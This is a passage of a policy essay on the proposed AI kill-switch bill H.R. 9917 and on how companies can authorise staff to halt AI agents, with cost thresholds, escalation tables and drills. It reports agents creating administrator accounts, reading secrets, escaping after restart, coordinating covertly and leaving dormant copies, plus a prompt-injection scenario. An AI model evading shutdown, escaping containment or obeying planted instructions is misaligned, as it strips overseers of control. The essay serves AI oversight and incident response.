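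The reply is good but incomplete, because the bill would not repeal the export rules that the government used in June. Officials who could not meet the bill's conditions might use those rules again.

The bill's limits are also weaker than they look. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request fails. The system stays off in the meantime, so a company may go a week without it before the Secretary explains the order. The company can go to court sooner, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

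The bill also does not say when an order ends. Unlike the Environmental Protection Agency's 60-day orders, an order against an AI company could last indefinitely unless the Secretary lifted it or a court overturned it. An expiry date would force the government to defend an order before a judge to extend the stop, though it would not prevent the government from issuing a malicious one.

### Customers who depend on the model

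TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that a shutdown would disrupt businesses that depend on the model. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure.

In 1993, the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Federal agencies would have held keys to decode the calls. Critics argued that the keys would be an attractive target for thieves, and in 1994 a researcher showed that users could bypass the feature that gave the government access. The government later abandoned the plan.

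The comparison is partly unfair because H.R. 9917 would give officials no key for an intruder to steal. But an intruder might take over a company's own shutdown mechanism and cut off every customer at once, and a law requiring such a mechanism would create this risk at companies that would not otherwise have built one. Large developers, however, already need some way to take down a faulty model, so the additional danger probably depends on how well they protect it.

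As for dependent services, the bill requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and it allows orders milder than a shutdown. Under the threshold formula, a milder order can be worthwhile at a much lower probability of a real incident. Suppose waiting for the facts would allow $200 million of further harm, and a full shutdown would cost the model's customers $300 million. The shutdown is worthwhile only if the probability of a real incident is above 60%. A restriction that would prevent the same harm for $20 million is worthwhile above about 9%.

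Officials would need to know in advance what harm an order would cause, and they mostly don't. A developer may not know which of its business customers use its model to run a hospital or a power station. The bill requires the company to notify users of an order where practicable, but notice would do little to help a hospital that has no fallback.

### Triggers that cover almost anything

Frazier objects that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when this would be justified. H.R. 9917 is reasonably clear on the first two points, since it names the Secretary and lists the actions a company must be able to take, but the objection is much stronger on when using the switch would be justified.

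Under the bill, a loss-of-control scenario occurs whenever a covered system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives examples, such as a model that alters its own safety restrictions or obtains its own weights without permission, but the definition is not limited to them and requires no minimum harm. It could therefore cover incidents that few people would want the Secretary of Homeland Security to handle. For example, OpenAI did not intend GPT-4o to flatter its users in April 2025, so a lawyer could argue that the model was pursuing an unintended goal and that this was a loss of control.

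So the figures of ten deaths and $100 million limit the government less than they seem to, because officials may be able to call unintended behaviour a loss of control even when it causes less harm.

Defenders of broad wording can point out that nobody foresaw agents using a software-package server as a message board, so a short list of exact triggers would have missed it. The bill also requires a proportionate response, so a minor incident should lead to a minor order.

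H.R. 9917 uses the same triggers for every order, from suspending one account to shutting down an AI system. Broad triggers for restrictions and narrow ones for a full shutdown would be safer. Hospitals similarly let worried staff call an emergency team, because a needless visit does little harm.

### Officials who know less than the company

CISA's staff know a great deal about network attacks, but deciding whether a model has concealed its intentions is a different task. The company will usually have better evidence and more people who can interpret it. Officials may act too late if they rely on the company's account, or stop a harmless system if they distrust it.

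Some doubt that CISA has enough staff even for its present work. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, urged Congress in November to ensure that the agency had the staff, technology and money to help protect water systems, hospitals and power grids. Senate appropriators recommended about $2.68 billion for CISA and protections for its staffing. H.R. 9917 would give the agency a demanding new task but provides no money for it.

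The bill lets the Secretary demand documents and testimony, and requires consultation with commerce and intelligence officials, who may know more about AI. These provisions can help in an investigation that lasts weeks, but officials would have little time to learn how an unfamiliar model works during a two-day attack.

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer introduced on 10 November with the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

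That review would bring AI oversight closer to aviation oversight, where officials have information about an aircraft before they decide whether to ground it. The review would not itself stop a running system. The two bills would work better together if the National Security Agency shared its findings with CISA.

Officials could also learn more from people inside the companies. Another proposal, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, went to a House committee in May 2025 and has not advanced since. Employees who saw agents on the internet in May 2026 could have warned an outside authority, but legal protection helps only if they recognise the importance of what they saw.

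### Systems that no single company can switch off

An order to stop an AI system works only if the company receiving it controls the system. A commentator quoted by TechRound argues that a kill switch depends on a central point of control that does not exist, because people copy, modify and distribute model weights beyond any single party's control. The commentator favours independent audits with real enforcement, but these would not recover a copied model either.

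The argument holds for models that anyone can download. H.R. 9917 covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or "similar mechanism", which probably leaves out a company that only publishes the weights. The bill requires that, when updating the definitions, the Secretary consider how companies make weights available, but changing the definitions cannot give a developer control over copies on other people's computers.

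For now, however, many of the most dangerous systems run on their developers' machines. *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from Lieu's office, reports that he made this point in a CNBC interview in August, saying that advanced closed-weight models were already hacking other companies without permission. OpenAI could have ended the July attack by shutting down its own computers if it had known the agents were there.

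Systems spread across several companies are harder to stop. If an agent's model runs at one company and its program at another, an order to the first may not stop queued payments. H.R. 9917 can reach a company that builds someone else's model into its own product, but only if that company also meets the revenue test, and most businesses that run agents would not. Cloud providers would generally fall outside the bill too, unless they offered the model themselves, even though they may be the only companies that can quickly switch off the program. SB 1047's rule for computing clusters would have filled part of this gap.

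### A switch that people trust too much

In his veto message, Newsom warned that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security. People may worry less about a dangerous system if they believe someone can always turn it off, and a company may release it sooner for the same reason.

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI system that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it. The article treats this scenario as science fiction, which is still true of disabling air traffic control. In July, however, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets and created 22 administrator accounts on the company's network. A stop that relied on those accounts and passwords might have failed.

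Supporters can answer that a switch which stops most systems is better than none, and that the requirement would expose companies that cannot stop their models. These arguments are convincing if someone tests the switch. At Buncefield, the independent switch could not operate, and nobody knew this until the tank overflowed.

H.R. 9917 requires companies to "maintain" the ability to shut down. The Secretary could require regular tests by rule or investigate a company that seemed unprepared, but the bill itself requires officials to verify a shutdown only after they have ordered one. The first full test of a company's ability to shut down could therefore take place during an emergency.

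## How to write an advance authorisation to intervene

A company can give its own staff the authority to stop an AI system without waiting for a law. A first draft of the authorisation for the invented payments agent in the worked example could be two sentences long: "If the monitor raises an alarm, the engineer on call may cut off the agent's access to payments for up to four hours. If the engineer does not answer within five minutes, the deputy may do so."

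This specifies the trigger, the holder of the authority, the deputy, the measure and its maximum duration. During the incident, staff would still have to work out what else may keep running, whom to tell, what evidence to save, who reviews the decision, when the agent may start again, and what happens to an engineer who turns out to be wrong.

### The clauses

The trigger has to be something the engineer can see at the time. An engineer on night duty can't observe that an incident is 4% likely, so the company has to work out beforehand which alarms indicate at least that probability. The trigger should also include alarms that nobody can explain, as in OpenAI's 30-minute rule, and serious worry even when there is no alarm, as in hospitals. Chatham House, a British policy institute, wants governments to have emergency powers that start automatically under predefined conditions, with limits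 set by judges.

The authorisation should name a role, such as "engineer on call", because a named person may be on holiday. If the engineer doesn't respond within a fixed time, the deputy should take over, so that nobody has to judge whether the engineer is unreachable. The engineer and the deputy both need working passwords.

*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early proposal posted for criticism, proposes that technical experts diagnose an incident and accountable officials decide how to respond. That makes sense for a measure that affects the public, because expertise alone can't determine which trade-offs society should accept. But for a 20-minute hold on payments, separating the roles would waste most of the 20 minutes, and one engineer can do both jobs.

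The measure and its scope need exact wording, because "stop the agent" could mean shutting down its model, ending its program or cutting off its bank access. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, recommends containing a fault in the smallest possible unit, for example by disconnecting one outside service or switching to another model. In one of its invented scenarios, a planning agent reads a report containing a hidden instruction and orders an unauthorised shipment at night. With good controls, the company blocks that order and the agent's other work continues.

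The book describes staff who can see a fault but can't intervene as having only "limited control". Staff who can intervene but can't find the cause tend to shut down too much. The book presents a concept, with practical guides still to come, and focuses more on what staff can contain than on who may order containment.

When several companies run parts of one agent, the authorisation has to bind all of them. Perez recommends an interruption plan, agreed before release, that covers every party whose help would be needed to stop the system. He cites the fight against the 2008 Conficker computer worm, which depended on volunteers from many companies. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A contract signed beforehand would oblige the other companies to help, so the payments company wouldn't have to rely on goodwill alone.

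Reaching the maximum duration should have different effects for governments and companies. Perez wants government orders to state their reasons and to expire after a short period unless officials show again that the orders are necessary. This limits abuse, so the system should come back if officials do nothing. Inside a company, automatically restarting a dangerous agent would be reckless, so only the engineer's power to decide alone should expire. After four hours a manager has to decide, and the restriction stays until someone does.

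Staff should tell others after they act, since a duty to tell a manager first can easily become a duty to ask permission. Xiyue suggests dividing the information by purpose. Users need to know that access has paused and when to expect the next update, while investigators need much more detail. Details that would let someone repeat an attack should go only to people who need them for the repair.

For the first six hours, Xiyue advises preserving evidence before interpreting it. That means securing the logs, recording which version of the model was running, and saving the full sequence of prompts and outputs. If software copies these records automatically when the alarm sounds, preserving them need not delay the stop. Perez adds that essential records should be kept where the agent cannot access them.

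A reviewer should judge the engineer's decision by what the engineer knew at the time. The reviewer should also examine every trigger that nobody acted on, because otherwise only people who act risk criticism. The company should promise not to punish anyone who uses a listed measure in good faith, even if the alarm was false. Perez reports that California and Connecticut now forbid frontier developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. These laws protect people who report a danger, so a company still has to write its own protection for people who stop a system.

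### Weak evidence for cheap measures, a second person for costly ones

In the worked example, an alarm that was 8% likely to be real justified the $40,000 restriction but not the $400,000 shutdown. An authorisation can therefore let a monitor or a single engineer use cheap, easily reversible measures on weak evidence.

Having a second person review a shutdown makes a mistake less likely but takes time. Suppose an independent check has raised the probability of a real incident to 89%, and finding a second person takes ten minutes. If that person would catch half of the mistaken shutdowns and never block a correct one, the review saves $22,000 on average. If the agent is still causing $4,000 of harm a minute, the delay costs about $36,000 on average, so the review isn't worth it. If someone has already restricted the agent, without waiting for a second opinion, and cut the harm to $800 a minute,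 the delay costs only about $7,000 and the review is worthwhile.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly divides responses to far worse events into automatic circuit breakers for accidents, which are quickly reset, and authorised escalation against a system that resists. The most extreme escalation includes shutting down power grids, which needs approval at the national security level.

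### Three levels for the payments agent

The table adds a milder measure to the worked example, an automatic hold on payments. Perez recommends this kind of delay between an instruction and its irreversible effect when the action is dangerous enough to justify it. The example assumes that the hold and the restriction each prevent 80% of the harm, and that their costs grow steadily with time.

| | Hold | Restriction | Shutdown |
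|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One alarm | A positive independent check, or no result after 20 minutes | A positive independent check |
| Chance that the incident is real | 8% | 89%, or 8% without a result | 89% |
| Chance above which the measure pays | About 5% | About 5% | About 70% |
| Who may order it | The monitor, automatically | Engineer on call or deputy; automatic if neither answers | Engineer or deputy, together with the duty manager |
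| Measure | Payments and refunds wait | The agent loses access to payments | The agent stops and its keys no longer work |
| Longest duration without a new decision | 20 minutes | 4 hours | 24 hours, then executives review it |
| Cost of a false alarm | Up to $3,300 | Up to $40,000 | $400,000 |
| Whom to tell | Engineer on call | Duty manager and finance staff | Executives, bank and suppliers |
| Condition for ending it | A negative check | A negative check, or a tested repair | A tested repair and a staged return |

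The 5% is higher than the earlier 4% because the measure no longer prevents all the harm. The 70% is based on the restriction already being in place.

### One alarm, minute by minute

Suppose the monitor detects 40 refunds to new accounts at three in the morning. For the first 18 minutes, nobody can tell whether this is a real incident.

| Minute | If the incident is real | If the alarm is false |
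|---|---|---|
| 0 | The monitor holds all payments, copies the logs and pages the engineer | The same |
| 5 | The engineer has not answered, so the page goes to the deputy | The same |
| 7 | The deputy compares the refunds with sales records that the agent cannot change | The same |
| 18 | 38 refunds match no sale; the deputy cuts off access to payments and calls the duty manager | All 40 match sales of a recalled product; the deputy releases the payments |
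| 28 | The duty manager agrees to a shutdown | The deputy has recorded the false alarm and its cause |
| 35 | The agent stops, and staff start paying urgent suppliers by hand | Normal service, with closer monitoring for a day |
| 40 | The deputy confirms with the bank and the cloud provider that nothing is still running | Normal service |

In the real incident, the agent causes $28,000 of harm after the alarm. If everyone had waited four hours for the executives, it would have caused $960,000. The false alarm costs about $3,000 in delayed business. If the monitor had paged only the deputy and left the payments running, the first seven minutes alone of a real incident would have cost $28,000.

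The quick check can also be wrong. Over the worked example's 100,000 monitoring checks, it would clear 989 of the 999 false alarms but also nine of the 90 real incidents. Releasing payments after a negative result, instead of keeping them restricted for four hours, is worthwhile because it saves about $37 million on the false alarms and allows about $6 million of extra harm in the nine missed incidents. But the deputy should treat another alarm that day as grounds for restricting payments again, even if a quick check finds nothing.

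### When the agent may start again

Perez found no instrument in force that specifies who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence. He wants every government order to state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that the company has met them. A company can do the same in its own authorisation, and should choose a certifier whose project isn't waiting for the restart.

Gruetzemacher argues that staff must remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise they recreate the situation that led to the incident. After an accident, it may be enough to disable whatever let the agents coordinate. A system that resists control might have left dormant copies on other machines, so staff would also have to search for those.

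The authorisation should require staff to do four things before a restart: close the known escape route, explain why the agents looked for one, try to reproduce the behaviour after the repair, and account for every running copy. A condition that required only the first would have allowed OpenAI's restart in July 2026, after which its agents escaped again within a day.

Sometimes nobody can find the cause. Japan's AI Safety Institute points out that an AI system's behaviour is often hard to reproduce after an incident. If the company insisted on a complete explanation before restarting a useful agent, it might never restart it. It could instead let the agent handle 5% of payments again and check those by hand. If harm falls in proportion, a repeat of the incident would cost about $200 a minute, which the company can afford while it learns more.

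### Proving that an order is genuine

Authorising more people to order a stop gives an attacker more people to impersonate. Perez recommends that the system verify who sent an order and whether that person may order that measure. This check must run separately from the agent, which should not decide whether a valid order applies to it. The AI Safety Institute similarly recommends an isolated control interface with higher privileges, which keeps working when the rest of the system misbehaves.

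Strict checks can lock out the right people in an emergency, so the amount of proof required should depend on the measure. Any employee could trigger the 20-minute hold with an ordinary login, while a shutdown could require physical security keys from two people. A restart should need at least as much proof as the stop, because an attacker who can forge a restart can undo the stop. Where an agent controls physical equipment, Perez wants a marked manual control that anyone present can use without credentials.

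### Service for the people who depend on the system

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities have a duty to maintain a minimum service when an AI system stops. The service could be more limited than normal, but a hospital would still have to be able to triage patients and a bank to authorise payments. He found no such duty in existing law.

The fallback must not share the original fault. In another of the AI Safety Institute's scenarios, an attacker plants text in a company's list of answers, and the company's call-centre AI starts telling every customer that returns are free. Switching to a backup list solves the problem if the attacker has not tampered with the backup too. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a similar danger in an electricity grid, where other tools may keep using an AI assistant's bad advice and delay containment. Staff therefore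 have to stop the agent and find out where its output went.

A good fallback also makes people more willing to stop a system. Gruetzemacher expects decision-makers to authorise drastic measures more readily if they know the damage will be manageable. In the worked example, if paying suppliers by hand halved the cost of a shutdown, the original 29% threshold would fall to about 17%.

### Drills

Governments and research groups have begun to rehearse AI incidents. The American cybersecurity agency CISA held its first exercise in June 2024. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), more than 50 experts spent four hours on an undisclosed scenario, and the exercise emphasised how government and companies share information about threats. SecurityWeek reported that CISA would use the lessons in a playbook and test the playbook in a second exercise.

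Other exercises have focused on government decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet members in a simulated crisis. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation based on ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory. Participants had to coordinate across departments before they knew what had happened.

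Exercises like these can reveal that two officials each expect the other to decide. But to find out that an engineer's key has expired or that a second copy of the model is running, a company has to carry out the stop on a real system, or on a close copy if a live test would be dangerous.

For the payments agent, a tester could send harmless, marked refunds through the system at night without warning the staff. In some drills, the engineer on call should deliberately not answer. Others should use a false alarm, where the right response is to release the payments, or a forged stop order, where the right response is to refuse it.

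Many drills should start with an ordinary malfunction. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of them unintentional. Those incidents predate most of today's agents, so companies should still rehearse responses to attacks and to agents that evade controls.

### Which clauses rest on evidence

The hospital study of late emergency calls gives some support to the fixed deadline and the deputy, although it wasn't randomised. Accident investigations support mandatory triggers and a named person with the power to disconnect. These investigations are good at showing what went wrong once, but they can't show how often a new rule would prevent it. The case for checking every copy and requiring more than a quick repair before a restart comes largely from OpenAI's experience in one summer.

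The promise not to punish people has weaker support, because the surveys of workers' fears didn't test whether protection makes workers more willing to act. The four-hour limit, the second person and the order in which staff tell others are matters of judgement, and a company should expect to change them after its first few drills.

Official guidance doesn't yet fill these gaps. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented in May, describes plans by the US standards institute NIST for two sets of recommendations, including one on responding to AI misuse and malfunction.

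For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked incident response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, but not among the ten most important priorities. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. The ranking doesn't show what a playbook should contain.

### Measures an outsider can check

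An outsider can learn more from results than from the wording of an authorisation. The most useful result is the time from the first signal to an effective restriction in unannounced drills. Thapa and colleagues include the time from detection to containment among five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure. The measurement should end when the harmful activity stops, not when someone gives the order, and the company should publish its slowest times as well as its average.

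A few successful drills are weak evidence that a company can reliably stop its AI system. A company whose stop procedure fails 26% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing ten independent drills in a row. After 30 successes in a row, an outsider could be about 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 10%.

The share of triggers that staff acted on shows whether they use their authority. A company should report this for real alarms as well as drills, since people may behave better when they suspect a test. It should also explain each case in which staff did nothing.

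A very low cost of false alarms can be a bad sign. The payments monitor raises about 11 false alarms for each real one, but holding payments is still worthwhile. If the company reported almost no false alarms, its staff might be waiting for much stronger evidence than they need, or the monitor might be missing incidents.

The time to a safe restart should count only restarts after which the same problem does not recur for a set period, such as 30 days. OpenAI's two-day restart in July 2026 would look impressive if judged only on speed.

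Companies could choose easy drills or leave out bad results, so someone independent should run some of the drills and read the original logs. Perez reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees and the right to publish. Such an evaluator could choose the night of a drill and publish how long it took to stop the system.
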